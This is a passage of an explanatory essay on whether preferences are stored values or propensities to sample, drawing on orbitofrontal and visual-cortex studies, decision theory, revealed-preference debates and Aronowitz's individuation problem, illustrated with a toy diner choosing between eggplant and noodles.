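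### Does the brain compute value at all?

Many neuroscientists take the recordings to show that the brain puts all goods on one scale, like prices in a single currency. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt this. They accept that people can work out such values when necessary, but think people usually choose in other ways. Someone looking for an apartment might compare rents first, and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are too close to settle the choice.

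A process that never computes value can still contain quantities that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Sites differ in about twenty features that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of these features, and badly. Scouts then compete to recruit other bees to their sites. Better sites attract more followers, although no bee has worked out any site's overall value.

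Something similar could be happening in the recordings. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value increases, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Hayden and Niv suggest that the neurons may encode which option is present. This is a serious worry with only three options. If a neuron's three responses came in a random order, they would rise steadily with value one time in six and fall steadily one time in six, so a third of such neurons would appear to track value.

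Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. In a 2016 experiment by Rich and Wallis, a computer program could identify from orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice a monkey was being offered. If this activity encodes value, two offers of 0.05 millilitres shown together, in a combination new to the monkey, should produce much the same pattern as a single offer of 0.10. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. But even a clear failure wouldn't refute the structural model, because it needs only an ordering of the options, not values that add up. Their point about menus is more damaging, because even an ordering shouldn't change with the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when a better one accompanied it and strongly when a worse one did.

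They also describe the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", which is close to the individuation problem. Suppose the firing of some neurons matches a monkey's preferences perfectly, as far as anyone can measure them from its choices. To show that these neurons encode value and not just preference, we would need a case in which the monkey's values and preferences differ. But we infer its values from its choices, so we have no independent way to identify such a case. The structural theorist has the same problem when she says that the diner ordered noodles despite valuing the eggplant more.

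Hayden and Niv suggest that animals often learn directly what to do, instead of learning values. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In this kind of learning, an "actor" has a tendency to press each lever, which grows when pressing it turns out better than expected. It may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and always press the third lever. One can no longer tell from these tendencies that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

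This seems to support the dispositional model, but it also makes that model harder to accept. If a preference is a propensity, the animal firmly prefers the third lever to the fourth, yet it may seem more natural to say that it likes them equally and has fallen into a habit. A structural theorist could say this, but would then have to find the equal liking outside the actor.

Some evidence also supports a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, reports that searches for rival emotional and rational systems in the brain have repeatedly found a single representation of value. He also cites recordings from 2004 in which activity in parietal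 neurons tracked an option's expected utility rather than the probability of choosing it.

The propensity to choose an option can differ from its expected utility. A goalkeeper facing a good striker may do best to dive left 60 per cent of the time, even though both sides then have the same expected utility for him. A neuron that tracked his propensity would fire more for the left, while one that tracked expected utility would fire equally for both. So the 2004 finding suggests that some neurons encode more than a tendency to act. It doesn't refute the dispositional model, which doesn't require any neuron to encode the propensity.

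### Signs of sampling

The best-known evidence that brains sample comes from vision. An animal that has learned what the world tends to look like can use those expectations to interpret an unclear image. With no image, its visual system would have only the expectations to rely on. Brandeis University's *In dark, researchers get a glimpse of how brain sees* compares this to dimming a photograph, with the brain's own model contributing more as the details fade.

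This leads to a precise prediction. Suppose that 60 per cent of the scenes an animal meets are of a kind in which its visual system reports a vertical edge with probability 0.7, and in the other 40 per cent the probability is 0.2. Averaged over all scenes, the probability is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5

By the laws of probability, an animal with an accurate model must also expect a vertical edge half the time before it sees anything. If its neurons draw samples from this model, the pattern for a vertical edge should appear in half of their activity in the dark. Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, tested the general prediction in the visual cortex of awake ferrets aged from about one month to five. Spontaneous activity and activity in response to images became more alike with age, and the effect was specific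 to natural scenes. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, extended the idea into a theory of why visual neurons respond differently to the same image on different occasions. Samuel Gershman and colleagues have used sampling to explain why people's perception of an ambiguous image keeps switching between two interpretations.

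The ferret results fit Icard's account of credence well, but other mechanisms could produce them. In *Where's the Noise?*, Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015) built a network with no randomness and found that, after learning, it reproduced key features of spontaneous activity. Such a network could still be sampling, because computers routinely draw samples with deterministic programs. But the result does show that variable activity need not be noise added to an underlying signal.

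Sampling is compatible with storing probabilities. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* (2025) describes a network in which groups of neurons learn to reactivate spontaneously as often as the corresponding experiences occurred. The strength of the connections within each group stores that group's probability. *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (Asabuki and Clopath, 2025) proposes learning rules for a related problem, spontaneous activity that changes over time as the environment does. These are simulations and don't establish how real brains work. But if something like the first network is right, a brain can sample from probabilities that it also stores. The weights in Icard's room network, by contrast, stored none of the probabilities separately.

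The most relevant proposal for preferences is in Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*. When people judge which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving, the dots keep supplying new evidence, and people seem to add it up until the total reaches a threshold. Choices between two snacks show the same relation between speed and accuracy, although the picture of a snack contains all its information from the start. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that the additional evidence comes from memory, as a person recalls one relevant experience after another, each counting for or against a snack.

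Brain imaging gives this some support. In one study, people judged unfamiliar combinations of familiar foods, such as tea jelly, and their choices were related to activity in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In another, people first learned that certain squares went with certain circles, and then that one of the circles earned money. They often came to favour the square that went with that circle, though no square had earned them anything. The more a person showed this tendency, the more active their hippocampus was.

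Someone who has never tasted tea jelly can't have stored a value for it through experience. A structural theorist can reply that this person's tastes in tea and jelly imply a value. But the theorist is then no longer claiming that the person has a stored ordering of options, only that the person could construct one from other things. The imaging results don't show that different people, or the same person on different days, would construct it the same way.

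### Counting while sampling

Neurons that encode quantities are not evidence against sampling. *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Kira, Yang and Shadlen, 2015) reports an experiment in which monkeys watched a series of shapes and looked towards one of two targets when they were ready. Each shape changed the odds that a given target would bring a reward. If the odds start even and three shapes multiply them by 10^0.5, 10^−0.3 and 10^0.7, the exponents add up to 0.9, so the odds become about 8 to 1 in favour of that target.

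Neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex kept a running total of this kind. More reliable shapes had a larger effect on both the firing and the choices, and the monkeys chose when the firing reached a certain level. So the decision relied on a sequence of samples, and the neurons also encoded a quantity. The samples came from the screen, but the monkeys had to remember what each shape was worth. If the diner decides by recalling meals, her brain could contain a similar total for the noodles. That total would last only as long as the decision, so finding it wouldn't show that she had a stored preference before she opened the menu.

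### What would make something a stored preference?

Aronowitz says brain data can't decide between the models until we have a theory of what it takes for a brain to represent a preference. Decision theory doesn't provide one, but general work on mental representation offers at least three criteria. Researchers should be able to decode the information from the brain state that supposedly carries it. Other parts of the brain should use that information. And changing the state should change behaviour as a change in the information would.

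Decoding is the weakest of these. A technician could predict a diner's orders from the receipts in the diner's pocket, but the receipts play no part in the diner's choices. Use and intervention rule out such cases. We can also ask whether the representation is explicit or implicit. It is explicit if each dish's value has its own state, which a simple rule could read and which could change without affecting the others. It is implicit if the values appear only in how the whole system behaves.

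Orbitofrontal neurons meet the criterion of intervention fairly well. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues electrically stimulated these neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices. Neurons for different juices lie side by side, so the researchers could not stimulate only one kind, but they got round this by using range adaptation. In the example of the two juices, two extra spikes a second are worth 0.4 units for grape, which has the narrower range, and 1 unit for apple. Stimulating both kinds equally should therefore shift a monkey's choices towards apple.

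Over 97 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, both monkeys leaned towards the juice with the wider range, more strongly when the ranges differed more. They also responded faster, as monkeys normally do when the juice they choose is worth more to them. On a rival account, the neurons encode only the identity of each juice, but then the bias's dependence on the ranges would still need an explanation.

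Currents of 100 microamps or more had different effects. Stimulation while the first of two juices was on the screen made monkeys favour the second. Stimulation during the second made them favour the first and made their choices more variable. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamps because they worried that the stronger currents might have spread to other areas. In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, choices again became more variable, but the relative value of the juices stayed the same. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, when the monkeys had nothing to compare yet, variability didn't increase. Error rates and response times were unaffected, so the monkeys probably hadn't just lost interest.

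These experiments suggest that we can alter the values being compared, and can also disturb the comparison without changing the values. They don't show that the orbitofrontal cortex stores the values. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing part of it made the relative value of juices change erratically. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no such disruption in rats after silencing another part. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. The region may instead supply predictions about the outcome.

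### Changing the values and changing the noise

Imagine a cleaner version of these experiments on the toy diner, whose values are 5.2 for the eggplant and 5.0 for the noodles and whose readings have a standard deviation of 1. In one condition, we alter the supposed store so that the noodles' value becomes 5.6. In another, we leave the store alone and double the noise in her readings. The table gives the percentage of occasions on which she orders the eggplant:

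| | One reading of each dish | Average of 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56% | 92% |
| Noodles raised to 5.6 | 39% | Less than 1% |
| Noise doubled | 53% | 76% |

Changing the value reverses which dish she usually orders, and more readings make the reversal more pronounced. Doubling the noise only moves her choices towards an even split, and more readings offset the added noise. If we found two parts of her brain that behaved like this, we would learn that one sets the centre of her readings and the other sets their spread.

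We still wouldn't have shown that the first part represents a value. Moving the opening of a Galton box shifts the heap of balls, and adding rows of pegs widens it, but the box represents nothing. So the other criteria matter too. The case for a stored value would be much stronger if the same state also determined what the diner would pay for the noodles, how far she would walk for them and how disappointed she would be if they ran out.

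Suppose it did all of this. The two theorists would agree about every result but describe the second intervention differently. A structural theorist would say that doubling the noise did not change the diner's preference but raised her rate of mistakes from 44 to 47 per cent. A dispositional theorist would say that it changed her preference from 56–44 to 53–47. No further recording could show which is right, but the structural description is more natural. If tiredness doubled the noise, we would say she was tired, not that she had come to like noodles more. This supports Aronowitz's claim that a tidy store would count against the dispositional model.

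The argument appeals most to realists about mental representation. Michael Rescorla holds that the success of a probabilistic psychological model is a reason to think the mind has states of the kind it describes. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that beliefs are stored representations that cause behaviour. Someone who takes the same view of preferences would have good reason to identify the diner's preference with the state that sets the centre of her readings. Opponents such as Eric Schwitzgebel think that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. If preferences are also patterns of dispositions, the stored state explains why the diner has her preference but isn't the preference itself.

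Realism doesn't always favour the structural model, though. On Frank Ramsey's view, a degree of belief is a readiness to act. Icard instead places the propensity inside the head, as a propensity to sample. Such a propensity can be as real as a stored number and influence behaviour as much. A realist could accept it as the diner's preference if the experiments turned out differently.

They might well turn out differently if she chooses by recalling meals. Suppose she remembers ten bowls of noodles, five of which she would rate 4 and five 6. Her samples average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1. If we could implant the memory of one superb bowl that she would rate 10, the average would rise to about 5.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.7. Her brain would store memories of meals rather than a value for noodles, and because those memories produce both the value and the noise, we could not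 change the value without changing the noise.

This result would refute a structural model that posits a separate record of each dish's value. A structural theorist could still call the average of her memories her true value for the noodles, and say that she misreads it whenever she thinks of a bad bowl. A dispositional theorist could say that her preference is her tendency to recall those bowls and rank the dishes accordingly. Both would accept the same account of her memories and how she uses them, so a more detailed brain scan would not help decide between them.

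## Can decision theory or the virtues of a good theory decide?

Structural and dispositional theorists both take the word "preference" from decision theory. Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't tell us which part of the diner the word applies to, because its ideal agent has no "inner workings". By this she means facts about an agent's parts and representations that go beyond which inputs lead to which choices. It makes no sense to ask whether the ideal agent represents utilities as numbers or as symbols, or has one record of them or several. We therefore can't find the diner's preferences by looking for the part of her that matches a part of the ideal agent.

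### An agent with nothing inside

The argument starts from the purpose of the ideal agent, whom Leonard Savage introduced as a means of finding criteria for choosing between courses of action. Frank Ramsey distinguished beliefs as feelings we can introspect from beliefs as a basis of action, and held that probability measures only the second. In real people, the causes of an action can differ from the reasons for it. Someone may gamble because he is stressed, or open the fridge out of habit. The ideal agent acts only for reasons, so once we have stated her reasons, we have described all the causes of her actions. Since she is an idealisation, she has no features beyond those her role requires.

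Decision theorists sometimes write as if credences and utilities were items in the ideal agent's mind. Aronowitz asks whether their arguments for the theory depend on this, and Dutch book arguments clearly don't. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.7 that the afternoon will be dry and 0.4 that it will be wet. She should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is dry, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is wet. If she buys both, she spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. She loses the same ten cents whether she stores the two credences or arrives at them by sampling.

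We can set a similar trap for the diner. Suppose she has a voucher for the Xi'an noodles. Looking at the short menu, she pays ten cents to exchange it for an eggplant voucher. Then she notices the Lanzhou noodles and pays ten cents to change back, so she has her original voucher and twenty cents less. According to the structural model, her preferences satisfied IIA throughout, and she paid the second time because she had new evidence about them. According to the dispositional model, her preferences changed. She loses the money either way, so we can't use the loss to decide between the models.

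An example from the philosopher James Joyce looks more promising, because it concerns credences and not the bets they lead to. An urn contains coins with every possible bias, in unknown proportions. If we treat all biases as equally likely, our credence that a coin drawn from the urn will land heads is 0.5, the same as for an ordinary coin. Joyce objects that even this assumption presupposes far more information than we have. For instance, it implies that we are exactly 20 per cent confident that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

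Aronowitz replies that an ideal agent's credences are informative only to the extent that they would let her act differently in different situations. If she treats all biases of a coin as equally likely and sees three heads in a row, her credence in a fourth rises to 0.8, whereas it would stay at 0.5 for a coin she knew to be fair. She would also accept a bet at slightly better than 4 to 1 that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, while someone who admitted having no idea what the chance is might refuse. So Joyce's objection also concerns what an agent would do, and two agents who would always act the same way can still differ internally.

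### When thinking takes time

Aronowitz compares ideal agents to the idealised machines of computer science. Turing machines and abacus machines can compute exactly the same functions, and we don't usually think they differ deeply. A non-deterministic Turing machine, which can in effect follow every branch of a calculation at once, can't compute anything that an ordinary one can't, but an ordinary machine may have to try the branches one after another. With 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion branches, each only 40 choices long. This difference doesn't matter if we care only about the answers, but it is enormous if every step takes time. So even a slight departure from the ideal can make inner workings matter.

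The same is true of diners. Someone who averages 100 readings of each dish, each with a standard deviation of 1, orders each dish as often as someone who takes a single reading of each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the toy values of 5.2 and 5.0, both order the eggplant 92 per cent of the time. But if each reading takes a second, the first diner takes more than three minutes to order and the second takes two seconds.

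This doesn't help with the individuation problem, though. These two diners have different mechanisms, and a waiter could tell them apart by timing them. Structural and dispositional theorists agree that the slower diner takes 200 readings and makes the waiter wait. So an imperfect agent's inner workings can matter without showing which of them are her preferences.

### Are preferences mental states?

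One response is that decision theory is about minds, at least when economists use it to explain behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016) defend this view, which they call mentalism, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs in economic theories only redescribe what people do. Dietrich and List reply that we believe in electrons because our best physical theories require them, and our best theories of choice similarly require something that plays the role of preferences. Unless we have reason to doubt those theories, they argue, we should accept that preferences are real, even if the theories simplify them.

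Dietrich and List also explain why imperfect choosers are harder to interpret. If someone's choices (without risk) satisfy all the standard conditions of rationality, exactly one preference ordering fits them. Amartya Sen gives an example of a reversal like the diner's, in which a dinner guest chooses a medium apple over a small one when a large one is also available, but chooses the small one when the large one has gone. The guest may care about not taking the biggest apple on offer, or may want a big apple but obey a rule of politeness. Dietrich and List hold that there can be a fact about which explanation is true, because the two imply different thoughts and may predict different choices in other situations.

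Mentalism therefore encourages us to think that the individuation problem has an answer, but it doesn't supply one. The explanations of the guest's behaviour describe different mental processes, whereas the two models of the toy diner describe the same one. Saying that the diner's preference is whatever motivates her choices doesn't help either, because both the values at the centre of her readings and her propensity to have those readings help to produce her orders.

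Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, raises a further problem for mentalists who are functionalists, meaning that they identify mental states by their causes and effects. If they don't restrict what counts as a mental variable, their claims become no more than claims about dispositions. For example, we could stipulate that the diner values eggplant 0.2 more than noodles whenever her brain as a whole makes her order it 56 per cent of the time. She would then have this "value" simply because she had the propensity. If functionalists restrict the variables to something more definite, they make claims about the brain that may turn out to be false.

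The structural theorist faces the same choice. If having the propensity is enough for the diner to have hidden values, those values can't be an independent standard by which her readings are wrong. If the propensity isn't enough, we need evidence that she has them.

### Preferences as choices or as dispositions

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with economists who treat preferences as redescriptions of choices. She doesn't deny that people have minds, but she thinks the models should leave open what causes a choice, because people choose from impulse, habit, duty and calculation, and researchers have applied the same models to rats and pigeons.

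Thoma's main argument concerns how finely we describe the options. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her as consistent, a theorist has to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day. If ten yes-or-no circumstances could affect her choice, there are 1,024 ways of having coffee to compare with 1,024 ways of having tea. Thoma doubts that people have an attitude to each of these options. We would ordinarily explain the two choices just by the person's liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm.

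A common objection is that we can't infer people's preferences from their choices without knowing what they believe. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado has not shown that he prefers wasabi. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that theorists must refer to mental states when they describe a person's options, but maintains that the person's preferences among those options can still be behavioural.

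This view would dissolve the individuation problem. If the diner's preferences only redescribe her choices, we don't need to find the part of her that they refer to. But then we can't say that she understood the menu and still ordered something other than what she preferred. The problem may also return for desires, because Thoma still uses them to explain choices. If the diner wants spicy food, we can ask whether her desire has a fixed strength that she sometimes misjudges, or is a tendency to want it more on some evenings than on others.

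In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both mentalism and behaviourism. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, and Tony because he believes Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. They make the same choice with different preferences, so preferences can't simply be choices. Guala takes them to be dispositions that depend on a person's beliefs and can have many causal bases. For example, after pepperoni pizza makes him ill, Tony refuses it once from a gut feeling, once because he remembers the illness and thinks it over, and later out of habit. His preference is the same each time, but a different mechanism underlies it.

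Some of these mechanisms aren't psychological. Guala describes a hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs and prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. Each of the three members ranks the candidates consistently, so the cycle comes from the voting rule. It would be strange to look for a hidden ordering that the committee was misreading.

On Guala's view, a stored ranking and an arrangement like the pegs in a Galton box could be two bases for the same preference. Whether the diner stores an ordering would then be a question about what underlies her preference, not about what it is. This seems to favor the dispositional model, but a structural theorist can appeal to the role of beliefs. Tony goes to Bella Napoli because of a belief about Vesuvio's opening hours that might be false. Similarly, the diner may be disposed to order the eggplant whenever she reads her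 own tastes correctly, and the noodles when she misreads them. A dispositional theorist would deny that there is anything for her to misread. So Guala's view can remove the dispute about storage but leave the dispute about whether she can be mistaken about her own tastes.

### Should we prefer the more rational agent?

If we can't learn from decision theory where preferences are, we might still choose the description that brings the diner closest to the ideal. The structural agent matches the ideal agent on two of Aronowitz's three counts of rationality, and the dispositional agent matches it on one. But which agent is closer to the ideal depends on how much each count matters. The dispositional agent is closer whenever choosing in line with one's preferences gets more than half the total weight. Aronowitz sees no principled way to set these weights.

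She also doubts that we should use the result if we had it. If one account represents people as only slightly more rational than another does, the difference is too small to decide much. If it represents them as far more rational, choosing it for that reason would seriously bias our view of people. Researchers want to find out how rational people are, and they can't do that by always preferring the theory that represents people as more rational.

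Aronowitz recalls hearing a defender of this practice ask whether a psychological theory even explains a behaviour if it doesn't explain why the behaviour is rational. Scientists generally prefer theories that explain more, and this is harmless as long as they aren't investigating which things have explanations. But researchers who study approximate rationality are often investigating which behaviours are rational, so if they count only rational explanations as good ones, they have partly answered their question in advance.

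The case for favouring rationality comes from Donald Davidson and David Lewis. As Icard describes their view, an interpreter ascribes the probabilities and utilities that make most sense of what a person does, assuming that she maximises expected utility. Attributing beliefs and desires at all then involves some preference for rational readings. Dietrich and List apply Davidson's "principle of charity" to the guest with the apples, arguing that calling the guest irrational would be a bad explanation.

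Charity helps with the guest because politeness is a sensible motive and we could look for other signs of it. It gives less guidance about the diner. A charitable interpreter might credit her with stable tastes and excuse some bad orders, or accept that her tastes vary and credit her with always ordering what she prefers. Unlimited charity would also have us say that she wants to order exactly what she orders. Lewis thought that interpreters need limits on what people can plausibly believe and want. Such limits may rule out that reading, but the structural and dispositional models both give the diner ordinary tastes in food. If we need charity because we couldn't make sense of a thoroughly irrational mind, either model makes her rational enough.

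### The tiny agent and the massive sampler

Aronowitz thinks that simplicity and explanatory power favour one model over the other in extreme cases. Suppose the diner's orders vary so much that a structural theorist has to say she has almost no access to her own preferences. If the dishes are still worth 5.2 and 5.0 but her readings have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1, a single reading of each leads her to order the eggplant 50.3 per cent of the time. We would have to watch more than 100,000 dinners to be reasonably sure that she leaned towards it. Aronowitz calls this the "tiny agent" model, because the rational decision-maker inside the diner has very little information or influence, so her hidden values explain almost nothing about what she orders.

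Now suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and she averages 1,000 readings per dish. She then orders the noodles about four times in a million, so it is simpler to say that she prefers the eggplant. A dispositional theorist can still say that her preference is a propensity to sample and that she samples a great deal, which Aronowitz calls the "massive sampling" model. But the propensity was supposed to explain why her choices vary, and they hardly vary.

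She places ordinary people somewhere in between. The decoy experiments show that we aren't perfectly consistent, but we generally choose too well for our choices to be mostly noise. Psychologists disagree about how consistent people are, so we may not know which extreme we are closer to.

One person can also be near either extreme, depending on what she is choosing. Agranov and Ortoleva's students often changed their minds about hard pairs of lotteries, but almost never did when one lottery was clearly better. The toy diner's formula covers both kinds of choice, so we don't need to make the odd claim that a student has a stored ordering for the easy questions and only a propensity for the hard ones. With one reading of each dish, the diner chooses the better one 56 per cent of the time when their values are 0.2 apart and 99.8 per cent when they are 4 apart. Structural and dispositional theorists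 can both use this formula.

Structural and dispositional theorists can both use hidden values to describe choices among many options more simply. With 20 dishes there are 190 pairs, and 20 values are easier to write down than 190 separate propensities. If the 20 values predicted all 190 frequencies, this would be a good reason to use them. But a dispositional theorist can treat them as a summary of the diner's propensities, so their simplicity supports the formula but doesn't establish which part of it is her preference.

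### Do preferences explain anything?

Thoma also appeals to simplicity against mentalism. She argues that if "preference" just means the whole process that leads someone to choose coffee, then saying they chose coffee because they preferred it explains nothing.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, replies that preferences explain patterns of choice better than they explain single choices. Suppose we have seen the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. "She always chooses coffee over tea" then fits everything we have seen, but it is wrong as a claim about what produces her choices, because a meeting would lead her to choose tea. A claim about preferences therefore rules out some mechanisms, even if it doesn't specify the actual one. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a "program explanation". Beck argues that behaviourists can't offer one, because they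 say nothing about what produces the choices.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends revealed preferences with a different theory of explanation, on which we can explain things by unifying them, without always identifying their causes. By that standard, even a preference that only redescribes choices might explain something.

Both models of the diner can meet either standard. A 56–44 propensity to sample applies to dinners she hasn't eaten yet, and it rules out mechanisms that would make her order the eggplant every time. The structural model would unify more if one set of values predicted both her orders and her other reactions to the dishes, but that advantage would depend on what we discovered about her.

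### Theories, memories and changing wants

Which model is more plausible can also depend on what a person is sampling. Some psychologists describe learning a new theory as sampling from a space of possible theories. If a gardener wonders which of 20 factors affect her tomatoes, there are over a million possible combinations. On a structural model, she would already have a probability for each, including those she will never think of. Aronowitz finds it more natural to say that she is disposed to think of some combinations and not others. The possible theories may well exist outside the gardener, but how readily she thinks of each one is a fact about her.

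Memory differs from preference because past events provide an independent standard. Suppose a witness saw a red car and, asked ten times about its color, says red seven times and blue three times. Her three "blue" answers are wrong whether she decodes a stored trace or constructs the scene afresh each time. If she were reporting a taste, only a structural theorist could call the three answers wrong. The theories of memory disagree about whether she had an accurate trace all along. If returning to the street made her answers more accurate, we might suspect that she had a trace that was hard to reach, although the street could also have helped her construct a better scene.

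Aronowitz takes her two descriptions of wants that change over a life from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. In what Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution, people gradually learn what they wanted all along. In his Unchanging Utility Solution, people keep the same dispositions but face new circumstances. Aronowitz also mentions the possibility that dispositions depend so heavily on context that a person has different values at different times.

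Suppose a woman of 25 wants adventure but expects to want security at 60. If by then she will have learned what she wanted all along, she should treat her later opinion as evidence and perhaps start saving now. If her dispositions will stay the same but her circumstances will change, she should plan for the new circumstances, but she has no reason to think she is wrong about what suits her at 25. If her values will change, she needs some way to weigh her present values against her later ones.

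Her history might help us choose between these descriptions. If she gets one independent reading of fixed values each year, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of her average falls to 0.5 after four years and 0.2 after 25. Someone learning in this way should change her mind less as she gets older. If her wants shift as much at 60 as they did at 20, learning is a poor explanation.

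### Norms for imperfect agents

Aronowitz concludes that we need a further constraint that neither ideal theory nor descriptive science can provide alone. She suggests looking for norms specific to imperfect agents, concerning such things as efficiency, partial coherence and how people learn over time. She doesn't say what the norms are, but thinks we may already have some of them without recognising what kind of norm they are. Millgram (2019) recommends a similar change in the study of agency. Philosophers usually try to understand defective agency through the ideal, whereas Millgram takes research on bounded rationality as a model. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Aronowitz's argument, and it is an open question whether such norms would help with the individuation problem.

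Icard's suggestion that norms should concern how many samples people draw gives us something to test. Suppose the toy diner would enjoy the eggplant 0.2 units more than the noodles every evening, and each pair of readings costs her 0.001 units in time and effort:

| Readings of each dish | Average enjoyment | Enjoyment minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.111 | 5.110 |
| 20 | 5.147 | 5.127 |
| 100 | 5.184 | 5.084 |

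The best number of readings is about 20. But if her appetite changes from evening to evening and her first reading is always right about tonight, any further readings are a waste. Whether the norm of efficiency favors extra readings therefore depends on whether she has anything to misread. Evidence that extra readings improved her dinners would support the structural model, but not conclusively, because a dispositional theorist could say that the diner has a 56–44 preference and would enjoy her dinners more if it were firmer.

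We can also ask how much bias she should tolerate. Suppose one sampling method is unbiased with a standard deviation of 8, and another is 2 too high on average with a standard deviation of 3. After *n* independent samples, their average squared errors are 64/*n* and 4 + 9/*n*. The biased method is better for up to 13 samples, and the unbiased one is better from 14 onwards, so someone with time for only a few samples should accept the bias. This norm is easy to apply when she is estimating a fact about the world. To apply it to her own tastes, we need a standard against which her readings could be too high, and the structural theorist's hidden values are the obvious candidate.

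A norm of partial coherence seems to suit the dispositional model better. The structural agent already satisfies IIA, so she can't improve. But if a decoy moves a dispositional agent's preference from 56–44 to 45–55, we can tell her that a smaller shift would be better. The structural theorist can answer that the norm applies to the agent's beliefs about her preferences, and that these beliefs can also be more or less coherent.

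These norms therefore don't all favor the same model, and people who already accept one model may find the norms that suit it more natural. We could use a norm to decide between the models only if it had support that doesn't depend on either, such as evidence that people who follow it are healthier or enjoy their meals more.
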